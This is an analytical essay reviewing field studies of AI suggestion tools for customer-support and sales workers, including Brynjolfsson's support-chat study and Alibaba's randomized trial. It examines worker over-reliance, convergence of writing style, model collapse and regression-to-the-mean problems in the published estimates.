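Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers, especially sceptics, came to value the suggestions. But they also note that skilled workers' adherence rose as fast as other workers', despite smaller gains and some falls in quality. Some workers may therefore be relying on the tool "beyond what is optimal in the long run". This covers more than over-reliance in a single chat because it includes harm to later versions of the tool, so a worker could serve every customer well and still follow too many suggestions.

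The departure of sceptics can't explain the whole rise in adherence, since individual workers' adherence also rose. Improvement in the tool also looks like a weak explanation. The supplier updated it at most once a month, and workers who joined late in the rollout gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early.

The evidence about sceptics is less convincing than it looks. The researchers argue that if the tool simply hadn't suited workers with low adherence, their adherence would have stayed low. But they picked out this group by its first-month adherence, and some workers in any such group are there by chance. A worker who happened to get poor suggestions in the first month will probably follow more in the second without any change of mind, which is regression to the mean again, this time in adherence. By the same logic, the most adherent third should have fallen back,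 but it stayed just above 50%, which suggests there was also a real upward drift. The rises by skill and length of service don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't form those groups by adherence.

If adherence rose because workers appreciated their better results, it should have risen most where the tool helped most. Among weaker workers, adherence and results did rise together. Their speed and quality both improved, and some evidence from software outages suggests that workers kept part of the gain when the tool was down. But adherence rose faster among workers with more than a year in the job than among newer staff, even though the longer-serving workers gained almost nothing in resolutions per hour. A large improvement in their own results therefore can't explain why their adherence rose.

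The most skilled workers may have valued the tool because it made their work less unpleasant, even if it didn't help them solve more problems. After the rollout, customers wrote more politely to workers of every skill level, though the improvement was smallest for the most skilled. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter overall. Workers with the tool were also less likely to leave, including the most skilled, although the company may have given access to people it expected to stay. Whether customers benefit too depends on the quality of the replies.

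Results did not keep improving as adherence rose. The productivity gain appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then levelled off. The time saved per chat fell from 4.8 minutes in the third week to about 3.5 in the thirteenth. At first sight, this suggests that workers gained little from the extra suggestions they followed.

The test is weak, as a rough calculation shows. The most and least adherent fifths of workers differed by more than 30 points in adherence and by 0.22 in resolutions per hour. Even if adherence caused that whole difference, a ten-point rise would add only about 0.07 resolutions per hour, too little to detect reliably in the monthly estimates. The workers included in the estimates also change from week to week, because only those who joined early have a long record with the tool.

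The main evidence for over-reliance is that quality fell among the best workers while adherence rose among the top third. If rising adherence caused the harm, quality should have been close to normal in the first month and worse by the fifth. The paper reports only an average for the whole period after workers got access, so it doesn't show whether the loss grew over time or appeared at once, as it might if a new window on the screen distracted workers.

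Part of the fall may come from luck rather than the tool. Suppose a worker normally solves 88% of chats but had a lucky three months before access and solved 91%. That luck helps place the worker in Q5, and the return to 88% then looks like harm from the tool. A longer record from before those three months makes the apparent loss smaller but doesn't remove it. Comparing the worker with others still waiting for the tool doesn't remove it either, because the regression ranks workers by their skill at the time of access and has no matching group of equally lucky workers who never got the tool.

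Brynjolfsson and colleagues check for regression to the mean by plotting resolutions per hour before and after access for three skill groups. Luck alone should have made the groups converge, with the top third falling and the bottom third rising, but all three rose. This makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation for the large gains in Q1, but it is weaker evidence about Q5. The chart again uses thirds, not fifths, and it shows resolutions per hour rather than the share of chats solved or the customer ratings, which fell in Q5. Both of those measures also helped determine who was in Q5, so they are especially likely to drop after a lucky spell. A general rise over time could also hide some convergence.

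Bonus pay may also have affected how the best workers used the tool. Managers told the researchers that companies often raise bonus targets when too many workers reach them. If targets rose because the tool sped up weaker workers, the best workers would have had more reason to accept a quick suggestion. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so this is a guess.

The equal adherence rates of strong and weak workers could mean that the best workers follow the tool too often or that the weakest follow it too seldom. But recorded adherence includes replies that workers would have typed anyway, and top performers probably type more of these because the tool learned from their chats. This fits the finding that top workers' writing changed less after the rollout than weak workers' writing did, even though both followed suggestions about equally often. So some of the top workers' recorded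 adherence is probably agreement, which can't have lowered the quality of their replies.

All of these tests are indirect because nobody recorded whether each suggestion was right. The researchers had the text of each message and the tool's output for it, so experts could have graded a sample and compared Q1 with Q5, though grading technical answers to software questions would have been a large job.

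There is a fairly good case that weaker workers were right to follow more suggestions. It is plausible but unproven that the best workers relied on the tool too much. The firmest finding is that skilled workers followed more suggestions over time, even though the tool did not measurably raise the productivity of the top fifth.

### How workers' language converged

The tool changed what workers wrote as well as how fast they wrote it. To measure the change in content, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to turn each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning or style. They then computed the cosine similarity of pairs of texts, which is 1 for texts with the same meaning and 0 for unrelated ones. For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68.

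Before the rollout, the same worker's chats from different months had a similarity of 0.67. Chats by workers in the highest and lowest skill quintiles had a similarity of 0.55, which stayed flat among workers without the tool and rose to 0.61 among those with access. If 0.67 is about the highest similarity possible when customers and problems differ, the tool closed half the gap between the chats of the best and weakest workers.

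Weak workers' writing changed more than strong workers' did, so weak workers probably accounted for most of the shift. Part of the change was improved fluency. About 80% of the workers were in the Philippines, and after they got access to the AI, their writing scored about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale of how much it resembled that of a native speaker of American English. Workers in the United States improved less.

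Weak workers may have learned to write like the best ones, but the similarity scores can't establish this. They compare strong and weak workers at the same date, when both had the tool, so the scores would also rise if both groups had moved towards a style of the tool's own. A better test would compare weak workers' new chats with the chats that top workers wrote before the rollout. The mix of customer problems may have changed too, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. A worker could also write like a top performer without being able to diagnose a payroll fault as well.

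### Whether copying deprives the tool of good examples

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that convergence could make later versions of the tool less effective at solving new problems, because the tool learns from workers' chats, especially those of top performers. Suppose a change in tax law produces a problem that is new to the tool. Without the tool, a top performer might ask a few questions, find a solution and leave a transcript that the next version can learn from. If the same worker instead sends the tool's adequate but incomplete suggestion, the transcript mostly repeats what the tool already produces.

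Bonuses make this worse because they depend only on each worker's own results. A good new answer helps one customer today and later, through the tool, many customers served by other workers. Even a worker who judges every suggestion perfectly may therefore write fewer new answers than would be best for the company.

A reply copied from an AI suggestion still has some value as training data. The data include outcomes, so the model can learn to make a suggestion less often if it often fails. But the model can't learn a better answer from these outcomes if nobody wrote one.

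The researchers looked for a decline and found none. They compared the first-month gains of workers who joined the rollout early, in the middle and late, so that each group had a different version of the tool. The gains were similar. But it was early for such a problem to appear. About 61% of the chats in the data took place without access to the tool, and even skilled workers with access didn't follow most suggestions. The product was also fairly stable, and the worry is about new problems. And because the groups were made up of different workers, smoother training for the later ones could have hidden a slightly worse tool.

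*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) is one of several papers from that year that model this kind of feedback in general terms. In its model, people who work together can make an effort themselves, rely on AI or not do the work at all. The better the AI performs, the more people use it, but the material they make with it then enters the training data and lowers its later performance. This deterioration is called model collapse. When developers retrain a model on its own output, unusual material disappears first, and the model's output becomes less varied and less accurate. The severity depends on how much AI-made text enters the training data.

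Losing unusual examples would be a particular problem for a support tool. At the software company, the tool saved the most time on moderately rare topics, for which it had enough examples but individual workers had little experience. If those examples became scarcer, the tool would get worse on the topics where workers need it most, while its greetings and password advice would stay just as good. An average such as resolutions per hour might hardly change.

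*Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds the loss of people who can catch errors. Its equation for the tool's quality in the next period is:

next quality = highest possible quality × (1 − γA) / (1 + ηΩ)

A is the average use of AI, from 0 to 1, and Ω measures how heavily people depend on AI relative to their own abilities. The constants γ and η set how much each reduces quality. If γ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, for example, quality falls from 84% to 78% of its maximum when A rises from 0.38 to 0.50 and Ω from 1 to 1.5. These values are invented, and the decline is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The equation also leaves out progress in the underlying language models, which has been rapid since 2020 and could outweigh a loss of this size.

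A model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues explains how sensible individual choices could produce such a decline. In it, a person's effort produces both knowledge that helps that person and knowledge that everyone can use. Accurate AI advice reduces the personal benefit of effort, so people contribute less to the shared knowledge. The AI's advice eventually gets worse because it draws on that same knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of this work, stresses that collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

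For the software company, the question is therefore how much less the best workers think for themselves once they have the tool. Adherence, the share of suggestions workers follow, is only weak evidence of this. On the appendix chart of changes within individual workers, the scale for the three skill groups spans just ten percentage points over five months, which doesn't suggest a collapse in effort. But workers can stop looking for better answers well before their adherence changes, and five months is a short time.

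A company can also interrupt the feedback. Its software records which suggestions workers follow, so the supplier could give less weight in training to messages that followed a suggestion and more to replies that skilled workers wrote themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest paying workers for their contribution to the training data. According to a manager they interviewed, some contact centres already have their most skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better alternatives.

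## Randomized trials of AI suggestions in customer chats

Alibaba randomly chose which workers got its AI suggestions, whereas managers at the software company chose who got the tool first. In Alibaba's trial, workers with low customer ratings used the suggestions about twice as often as workers with high ones. Ni and colleagues estimate that access sharply raised ratings in the lowest-rated group and lowered them in the highest-rated group. The tool's average effects on speed look reliable, but the contrast in ratings between weak and strong workers is much less so, because luck in the original ranking would have produced a good part of it without any AI.

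### How Alibaba ran the trial

The 5,940 workers were in their first year in the job and made up about 16% of Taobao's official support staff. Alibaba used their ID numbers to assign 2,895 to a group that would get the tool and 3,045 to a control group. Nobody had the tool for the first four weeks, starting on 26 December 2023. From 23 January to 19 February 2024 only the first group had it, and the next day Alibaba switched it on for everyone, which ended the comparison. The workers handled 2.56 million chats over the eight weeks.

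Before the trial, the groups looked alike on all 24 measures the researchers compared. The algorithm that matches customers with workers stayed the same. It considers past performance, so a Q5 worker may get different customers from a Q1 worker, but that was true in both groups.

The tool makes suggestions only at the start of a chat, while the worker finds out what is wrong and proposes a solution. It makes none during the resolution stage, which begins with the first message from Alibaba's standard procedures, or during the confirmation stage that follows, when the worker checks that the problem is settled. Any effect the tool has on these later stages is indirect.

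### Who used the suggestions, and how use changed

The least skilled workers (Q1) used the tool in 39.3% of their chats, and the most skilled (Q5) used it in 18.3%. The paper's calculations imply rates of about 25%, 22% and 18% for Q2, Q3 and Q4, so most of the drop comes between Q1 and Q3, and Q4 and Q5 used the tool about equally often. Use varied far more between individuals than between these groups. About 18% of the workers with access never used the tool, and 6% used it in every chat.

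At the software company, by contrast, adherence hardly differed by skill. The two studies counted use, chose workers and ranked them differently, which could explain some of the contrast between their results.

Alibaba's workers also used the tool less in chats that began while they were serving more customers. This suggests they weren't mainly clicking on suggestions to save effort under pressure, though busy workers may also have had no time to look at them. They used the tool more when a customer was making contact for the first time, which seems sensible because returning customers have often already heard the standard answer.

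Use rose over the four weeks, entirely because workers sent more suggestions unchanged, while edited use stayed roughly flat. Ni and colleagues take the rise as a sign of growing familiarity, but sending a suggestion unchanged gives the least evidence that the worker checked it. The growth may still reflect warranted trust, because a worker who has learned that the suggestions are usually fine has little reason to edit them. Testing this would require knowing whether the extra suggestions workers accepted in week four were right as often as the ones they accepted in week one.

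Changes in the roster could also account for some of the rise, because the trend averages over whoever was working on a given day, and workers with access took chats on only about ten of the 28 days. The paper doesn't chart the trend by quintile, so the trial can't show whether the best workers came to use the tool more, which was the puzzle at the software company.

### Average effects

With access to the tool, workers identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster (about three seconds) and finished the whole chat 1.1% faster (about six seconds). Ratings rose by 0.042 stars and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points. The estimated change in retrials, which measure whether problems stayed solved, was 0.0 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.4, ruling out all but a small effect. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's rules, which the tool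 didn't change. Workers could explain a refusal sooner and more politely, but they couldn't approve a request the rules didn't allow.

These are effects of access, averaged over all chats, including the majority in which the worker ignored the tool. To get the effect of use, the researchers essentially divide the effect of access by how much access raised use. On days with ratings, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect on ratings of going from never using the tool to using it in every chat is 0.042 / 0.228, or 0.184 stars.

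The division is valid only if access affects customers solely through use. To test this, the researchers looked at workers who had the tool but never used it, who should show no effect. These workers identified problems no faster than the control group, which supports the assumption for speed. The support is weaker for ratings, which rose by 0.039 stars among these workers compared with the control group, almost exactly as much as in the treatment group as a whole. With a standard error of 0.030, this could easily be noise, as the paper treats it, but it could also mean that some of the average gain in ratings did not come from the suggestions.

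Workers with access to the tool don't seem to have put in less effort. They spent as long typing as before, though this is only a loose measure of effort because Alibaba records how long the cursor stays in the message box. They also sent more messages for each one the customer sent, while customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. Workers also replied faster in the confirmation stage, when the tool was no longer active.

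There is also little sign that weak workers absorbed the style of strong ones. Before the trial, the opening messages of Q1 and Q5 workers had a cosine similarity of 0.610. During the trial, it was 0.765 in chats where workers sent a suggestion unchanged, which is expected because the same software wrote for both groups. In chats without a suggestion, it was 0.600. Workers chose which chats to use the tool in, so the two sets of chats may differ in other ways, but any convergence seems to have ended when workers typed for themselves.

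### Effects by skill

| Quintile | Chats with use | Effect of access on rating (stars) | Effect on share of dissatisfied customers | Effect on time to identify the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (lowest) | 39.3% | +0.812 | −21.5 points | −6.6% |
| Q2 | about 25% | +0.185 | −5.1 points | −11.0% |
| Q3 | about 22% | +0.076 | −2.1 points | −11.5% |
| Q4 | about 18% | no clear effect | no clear effect | −7.4% |
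| Q5 (highest) | 18.3% | −0.283 | +7.0 points | −4.0% |

Every group found the problem faster, but only Q1 and Q3 had significantly shorter chats overall. Only Q5 had a clear change in retrials, which rose by 0.9 percentage points. This goes further than the results from the software company, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small losses of quality among the best workers.

The effects of use are much larger than the effects of access, especially in Q5, where workers used the tool least. Dividing the effect of access by the rate of use gives the effect on a worker who goes from no use to use in every chat, which is a loss of about 1.5 stars in Q5 (−0.283/0.183) and a gain of about 2.1 stars in Q1 (0.812/0.393). The paper's regressions produce nearly the same figures, −1.514 and +2.144, and also show a rise of 4.1 points in Q5 retrials.

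The figures for ratings are hard to believe if taken literally. The Q1 workers who got the tool had averaged 2.18 stars. A gain of 2.14 would bring them to 4.32, above the 4.01 that the Q5 workers had averaged without any help. The tool adds two lines of text at the start of an eight-minute chat, and its effect across all workers is 0.18 stars, roughly a tenth of the effect in either extreme group. Something other than the suggestions may be exaggerating the estimates for both extreme groups.

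### The divided-attention explanation

Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how top workers handle several customers at once. They first looked at time away, the time between a worker's message in one chat and their return to it after writing to someone else. In the paper's example, a worker spends five minutes of a nine-minute chat on another customer. Use of the tool was associated with more time away only among Q5 workers, and the increase came in the later stages, after the suggestions had stopped.

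Of the top (Q5) workers' moves, 50.1% were to another chat in its opening stage. The tool may have made it so easy to open the next chat that these workers neglected their current one. But without the same figure for top workers who lacked the tool, it is unclear whether 50.1% is unusual.

Customers waited longer for replies, again mostly in the later stages. More of them came back within ten minutes, but the number who came back later barely changed. A customer who returns that quickly probably left with an unanswered question, whereas a mistaken refund decision would usually take longer to notice.

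| Effect of use in Q5 | Estimate | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Time away, whole chat | +23.8% | p < 0.1 |
| Time away, resolution stage | +21.9% | p < 0.1 |
| Time away, confirmation stage | +27.3% | p < 0.05 |
| Time taken to reply, whole chat | +8.6% | p < 0.05 |
| Time taken to reply, resolution stage | +15.5% | p < 0.1 |
| Time taken to reply, confirmation stage | +17.4% | p < 0.05 |
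| Returns within ten minutes | +3.5 points | p < 0.01 |
| Returns from ten minutes to three days | +0.7 points | not significant |

Some of this evidence is weak. A p-value just under 0.1 means that a result at least this far from zero would occur about one time in ten if the tool had no effect, and the researchers examined many measures in five groups. The result for time away also depends on details of the analysis, and in another version of the paper's tables it is 26.3%, with a p-value below 0.01. The estimate for returns within ten minutes is the best-supported part of the argument.

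The delays also look too small to explain the loss in ratings. At Q5 workers' actual rate of use, the 23.8% increase in time away shrinks to 4.4%, or about eight seconds per chat, and the delay in replying shrinks to under three seconds. Even in chats where the worker used the tool, replies that were 8.6% slower added only about 15 seconds of waiting in total. Across all workers, using the tool made replies 5.7% faster and raised ratings by 0.184 stars. If the faster replies caused that entire gain, replies that were 8.6% slower would lower ratings by about 0.3 stars, rather than the 1.5 stars lost.

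Customers may notice a distracted worker in ways that reply times don't capture. Ni and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because nobody randomized how often workers switched between chats.

### Whether the best workers relied on the tool too much

The researchers considered other explanations for the losses in Q5. The mix of refunds, shipping fees and exchanges hardly changed in any quintile, so the losses probably didn't come from top workers getting harder chats. The AI's diagnoses matched the worker's own final label about as often in Q5 as in Q1, which suggests that it diagnosed problems about equally well for both groups. Time spent checking suggestions is also an unlikely cause, because top workers decided on them slightly faster than Q1 workers did and their replies in the opening stage didn't slow down significantly.

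Ni and colleagues also reject the remaining possibility, over-reliance, because Q5 workers used the tool least. These workers were also more likely to adopt suggestions that agreed with the final label (19.7%) than those that didn't (15.5%).

The first reason is weak evidence, because workers who rarely use suggestions can still be wrong most of the times they do. For example, a Q1 worker might accept 39 of 100 suggestions, 30 of which are better than what the worker would have written. A Q5 worker might accept only 18, 15 of which are worse than the worker's own reply. The Q5 worker over-relies on the tool far more, despite using it less than half as often.

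The paper's own estimates, if they are right, imply over-reliance in this sense. If using the tool lowers a top worker's rating by 1.5 stars, then using it in 18% of chats was much too often, whatever the mechanism. Divided attention would explain why those uses did harm. The researchers mean to rule out only the narrower claim that top workers accepted too many bad suggestions, and they acknowledge that the trial can't identify the best level of use.

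The paper's evidence on bad suggestions is thin because nobody graded the suggestions. A suggestion counts as consistent if its diagnosis matches the category the worker records at the end of the chat. But a worker who accepts a wrong diagnosis may well record it too, and the suggestion would then count as consistent. The measure also excludes the suggestion's second line, the proposed solution, which could be poor even when the diagnosis is right. And a match may mean little when most chats concern the same thing. Refunds make up 77% of chats in Q5. If the comparison uses the six broad categories the paper lists, two labels assigned independently would still agree about 61% of the time.

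Workers accepted mismatched suggestions only somewhat less often than matched ones. The most skilled workers (Q5) accepted them about four-fifths as often, while the least skilled (Q1) accepted 37.0% of mismatched suggestions and 40.4% of matched ones. Either workers at every skill level paid little attention to whether the diagnosis was right, or the final label is a poor guide to which diagnoses were right.

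The paper now rejects an explanation that one of its co-authors, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, once favoured. In *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*, a Tuck School of Business article about an earlier working paper, she attributed the decline to top workers relying on suggestions less sophisticated than their own solutions. The article adds that past messages from top performers heavily influence what the tool writes, so its suggestions should resemble what these workers would have said anyway. That makes a loss of 1.5 stars even more surprising. Researchers have used the same trial to support both explanations, so experts would have to grade a sample of the suggestions to decide between them.

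### How much of the pattern could be luck

Both accounts are based on the assumption that the tool lowered ratings in Q5, but regression to the mean is a simpler possible explanation. With about 37 earlier ratings per worker, a typical average would be off by about 0.3 stars by chance, so ratings in Q5 should fall and ratings in Q1 should rise even without the tool.

The control group corrects for this only if the analysis compares treated Q5 workers with control Q5 workers. The model behind the paper's estimates doesn't appear to do that. In words, it is:

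rating = worker's usual level + effect of the day + effect of access in that worker's quintile + controls + chance

The model uses the same day effect for every quintile, so it assumes that, without the tool, Q5 workers' ratings would have drifted as the average control worker's did. To allow for luck, it would need a separate time effect for each quintile, estimated partly from that quintile's control workers. The printed tables list no such term, and the tables that group results by hour have the same form. One appendix table compares treated and control workers within quintiles, but only on workload. Ni and colleagues write that random assignment compares treated and control workers within Q5. The experiment allows that comparison, but this regression doesn't seem to make it.

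The raw averages can be used to check the model's estimates. Treated workers' overall average rose 0.11 stars, from 3.16 to 3.27. Access accounts for about 0.04 of this, so the control workers' average must have risen by about 0.07. If the model subtracts this same increase from every quintile, each estimate should be close to that quintile's raw change minus 0.07.

| Quintile | Rating before | Rating during the trial | Raw change | Raw change minus 0.07 | Published effect of access |
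|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.80 | +0.73 | +0.81 |
| Q2 | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Q3 | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Q4 | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.03 | −0.04 | no clear effect |
| Q5 | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.28 |

They come close. If the estimates had instead compared workers within quintiles, the control workers' ratings would have had to change in a very odd way. Regression to the mean should have raised ratings in Q1 and lowered them in Q5, but the control workers in Q1 would have stayed about the same (0.80 − 0.81) and those in Q5 would have risen by 0.12 stars (−0.16 + 0.28).

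We can roughly estimate how large the push should be. If workers' averages followed a bell-shaped distribution, the gaps between the quintiles imply a standard deviation of about 0.65 stars. With 37 ratings per worker, chance makes up 21% of the variance in those averages, so each group should move 21% of the way back towards the overall average of 3.20, a fall of 0.17 stars in Q5 and a rise of 0.21 in Q1.

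But some workers had far fewer ratings than others. In one of the paper's analyses, 374 of 2,856 treated workers drop out when the model includes their earlier rating, presumably because they had none. Others must have had only a few. A worker with nine ratings has an error of 0.6 stars. If half the workers had 65 ratings and the other half had nine, the average would still be 37 ratings, but chance would make up 48% of the variance. The expected fall in Q5 would then be 0.39 stars, and the expected rise in Q1 0.49.

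Low-rated workers probably had the fewest ratings, because the average rating before the trial was 3.46 across rated chats but 3.16 across treated workers. Luck would then have affected Q1 more than Q5, which fits the uneven changes in the table. Ordinary learning may have added to the rise in Q1, since weak beginners have the most room to improve.

So luck could account for most or all of the apparent fall in ratings in Q5 and a large share of the gain in Q1. This is an inference from the published averages, not a result that Ni and colleagues report, and they may have made the missing comparison without publishing it. They also write that the results hold when they rank workers by other measures, such as speed. If ratings also fell among the fastest workers, that would be evidence against luck, because lucky ratings wouldn't put a worker in the fastest group. But the paper gives no figures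 for this check, and if it shows only that fast workers became slower, luck could explain that too.

The researchers could settle the question with their existing data by comparing treated and control workers within Q5. Or they could rank workers on the first two weeks of earlier ratings and use the next two weeks as the baseline, so that luck in the first two weeks would affect the ranking but not the baseline.

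### The results that luck threatens least

This problem does not bias the average effects, which compare all treated workers with all control workers without using the ranking. The differences in use are also fairly reliable. Ranking errors put some strong workers in Q1 and some weak ones in Q5, so if anything the true gap in use is larger than the measured gap between 39% and 18%.

The speed gains by quintile are also reasonably reliable, because good luck with ratings has little to do with how fast a worker identifies problems. All five groups became faster, and their estimated gains average 8.1%, almost exactly the effect in the whole sample.

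The rise in Q5 retrials falls somewhere in between. Customers who come back with the same problem probably gave low ratings, so a worker with lucky ratings may also have had unusually few retrials. But the link is likely to be weak, because only 15% of chats get a rating. If each extra star goes with a retrial rate five points lower, a worker whose average was a quarter of a star too high through luck would have about 1.3 points too few retrials among rated chats, but only 0.2 points too few among all chats. The estimated rise is 0.9 points. Grouping the results by hour instead of by day also changes the effect of use on retrials only slightly, from 4.1 points to 3.8, while the loss in ratings shrinks from 1.5 stars to 1.1.

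The retrial result still has weaknesses. With five independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would be significant by chance 23% of the time. Besides luck with ratings, the matching algorithm could also have made top workers diverge from the rest. It uses past performance, so it may have sent well-rated newcomers more customers or harder ones as the weeks went by. That could lead to more time in other chats, slower replies and more returning customers, with or without the AI. The missing comparison with control workers in Q5 would help here too.

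The trial gives good evidence that weaker workers use suggestions more and that the tool speeds up diagnosis at every skill level. It gives some evidence that top workers' customers come back more often. The claim that the tool made top workers' customers less satisfied needs a better test.

### Experience, type of chat and earlier contact with a chatbot

Grouping workers by length of service avoids part of the problem because it doesn't rely on a noisy ranking of past performance. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, also ran a randomized trial of AI suggestions for workers who chat with customers. According to Ni and colleagues' summary, the suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' sentiment, and less experienced workers gained more. New workers improve quickly even without AI suggestions, so this comparison also needs a control group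 with the same experience.

Zhang and Narayandas attribute the better sentiment to what workers wrote, which became more empathetic, informative and focused on solutions. At Alibaba, by contrast, the wording of workers' messages changed only in the opening stage, though their faster replies and larger share of the conversation continued into the confirmation stage.

The gains in the second trial also depended on what the customer wanted and whether they had dealt with a chatbot before. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute reports that the suggestions were most valuable in certain conversations, such as those in which the company is trying to keep a customer. In these chats the worker has some choice about what to say and perhaps what to offer, whereas Alibaba's procedures largely determine the outcome of a refund request in advance. That may be one reason the average effect on ratings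 at Alibaba was so small.

The institute also warns companies that use several AI systems in sequence not to treat them as independent. Taobao's customers go through a chatbot first, so Alibaba's results apply to customers the chatbot did not help. The same tool might have different effects at a company whose customers reach a worker directly.

Zhang and Narayandas's *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a separate field study at a meal delivery company, found that AI improved the mood of workers who only handled chats, especially newer and weaker ones, while workers who also served customers through other channels felt worse. The researchers think the AI changed the standard by which this second group judged the rest of their job. If newer and weaker workers enjoy the work more with the tool, they have a reason to use it often even if its suggestions are no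 better than their own.

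## Field studies in sales, retail and the supervision of AI agents

Suggestion tools tend to help less skilled workers most, but AI can also coach workers after a call, take over part of the job, or do the whole job while a worker supervises. Each arrangement requires different things of the worker and benefits different people.

| Form of help | What the AI does | What the worker has to do | Who gained most |
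|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Proposes a reply or a route | Decide whether to follow it | Weaker workers, in support chats and taxis |
| Coaching | Comments on past calls | Learn from the comments and apply them later | Middle-ranked sales agents |
| Dividing the task | Handles the routine opening of a call | Do the harder part that remains | Skilled sales agents |
| Working under supervision | Handles whole chats | Notice trouble and step in | Unknown |

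A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices tend to gain more from language models on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. More than 70% of the experimental studies reviewed used simple tasks, so the common finding that AI helps weak workers most partly reflects the tasks researchers chose.

### Coaching after the call

An AI coach analyses a sales agent's past conversations and gives feedback. The agent has to understand the feedback, remember it and apply it to a different customer, which is harder than clicking a suggested reply. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, tested such coaches in three randomized experiments at two financial technology companies.

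In the first experiment, 429 sales agents received training from either the AI coach or a human manager. Middle-ranked agents gained the most from having the AI instead of the manager, while those at the bottom and the top gained little. These gains are relative to training by a manager, so top agents may have learned about as much from the AI as they would have from a manager.

Luo and colleagues explain the two ends of the ranking differently. Bottom-ranked agents suffered most from information overload, because the software gave them more feedback than they could absorb. Agents who make many mistakes presumably get the longest lists of corrections. Top-ranked agents showed the strongest algorithm aversion.

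The later experiments tested remedies. According to Weingarden's *Coaching Sales Agents?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the researchers limited the feedback given to a new group of 100 bottom-ranked agents, whose performance then improved substantially, which supports the overload explanation. In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents to the AI coach, a human manager, or a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Both ranks of agents did best with the manager who passed on the AI's feedback, and the bottom-ranked agents gained more from this arrangement.

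The AI coach and manager together also beat the manager alone, so the AI's feedback must have contained something useful. Top agents' problem with the AI coach was probably more how they received the feedback than its content. The result is harder to interpret for bottom-ranked agents, because managers may have shortened the feedback as well as delivered it more kindly. Alibaba's two-line suggestions are unlikely to overload anyone, but some of its best workers may have ignored them for the same reason top sales agents resisted the AI coach.

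A more recent experiment tested automated feedback on support staff at an American software company. Hisham Abdulhalim and four co-authors published it online in September 2026 in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*. They built a model that predicts customer satisfaction from a call's transcript and from features such as interruptions and call length. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* that the comparison group received the company's usual coaching. The other agents could also check their predicted scores daily on a dashboard, and some of them saw their team's average alongside.

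Offering the dashboard had limited effects overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, though by less if they also saw the team average. The improvement among those who looked is weaker evidence than the overall result, because agents who check their scores may already have been trying to improve.

The researchers also used the model's predicted ratings to measure performance. An agent who learns that interruptions lower the score can raise it by interrupting less, whether or not customers are happier. Nordqvist gives no results by skill level, so it is unclear whether the team average discouraged weak agents or led strong ones to relax.

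### Dividing a sales call

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, studied a company that sells credit cards by phone. Agents there normally call people to find out who is interested and then persuade those who are. In the experiment, a chatbot that could hold spoken conversations found the interested customers for some teams and passed them to a human agent.

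The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to teams with or without the AI, and chose 40 agents from the top and bottom of the skill range. They measured creativity by how often agents successfully answered questions that the chatbot wasn't trained to answer. In a 2025 summary of the study, Temple University's Translational Research Center reports that agents with AI help answered 2.33 times as many of these questions and sold nearly twice as many cards, and that skilled agents gained more.

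Interviews with 28 agents, reported in Luo, Jia and colleagues' *From Mundane to Creative*, suggest why. Agents without the AI spent most of their time trying to get through, dealing with people who hung up and having very short conversations. For agents with the AI, almost every call was a real conversation. Skilled agents used these conversations to develop new scripts, and enjoyed the work more. Less skilled agents spoke to more customers they couldn't persuade, and described feeling nervous, demoralised and rejected. Many didn't want the company to expand the AI's role.

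Yet agents at both skill levels performed better with the AI. Weak agents could sell more and still feel worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that every agent finds two interested customers an hour without the AI and four with it. A strong agent sells to 30% of them and a weak one to 10%. With the AI, sales double from 0.6 to 1.2 an hour for the strong agent and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the weak one. The gap between them also doubles, and the weak agent now fails to sell to 3.6 interested customers an hour instead of 1.8.

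A tool that suggests what to say could instead narrow the gap between weak and strong agents. With two interested customers an hour, the gap would halve if the tool raised the weak agent's success rate to 20% and left the strong agent's at 30%. Suggestions can replace some of the skill that a weak worker lacks, whereas dividing the task leaves each worker with more of the work that requires skill.

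Adherence also doesn't apply here, because the chatbot sends agents customers rather than advice. Agents can't over-rely on it by accepting a bad suggestion. But it may drop people who would have bought a card, and the agents would never find out.

The experiment had many customers but few agents. If half of each skill group worked with the AI, each side of the comparison by skill had only about ten people. The explanation for the extra sales is also less certain than the sales result itself. The Translational Research Center attributes them entirely to greater creativity, but the experiment did not randomize creativity, and a chatbot may pass on different customers from those a human would. Even so, the result suggests that where AI takes over the easy contacts, weaker workers may fare worse than trials of suggestion tools imply.

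### Recommendations on prices, drinks and taxi routes

Following a suggestion in a support chat is unusually easy because it takes one click. In shops and taxis, it can mean giving up a familiar method or doing extra physical work.

The fashion retailer Zara has software that recommends price cuts during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies what happened when Zara introduced the software more widely and let managers overrule it. Each manager was responsible for prices in a whole country, so they were further from customers than the other workers discussed here.

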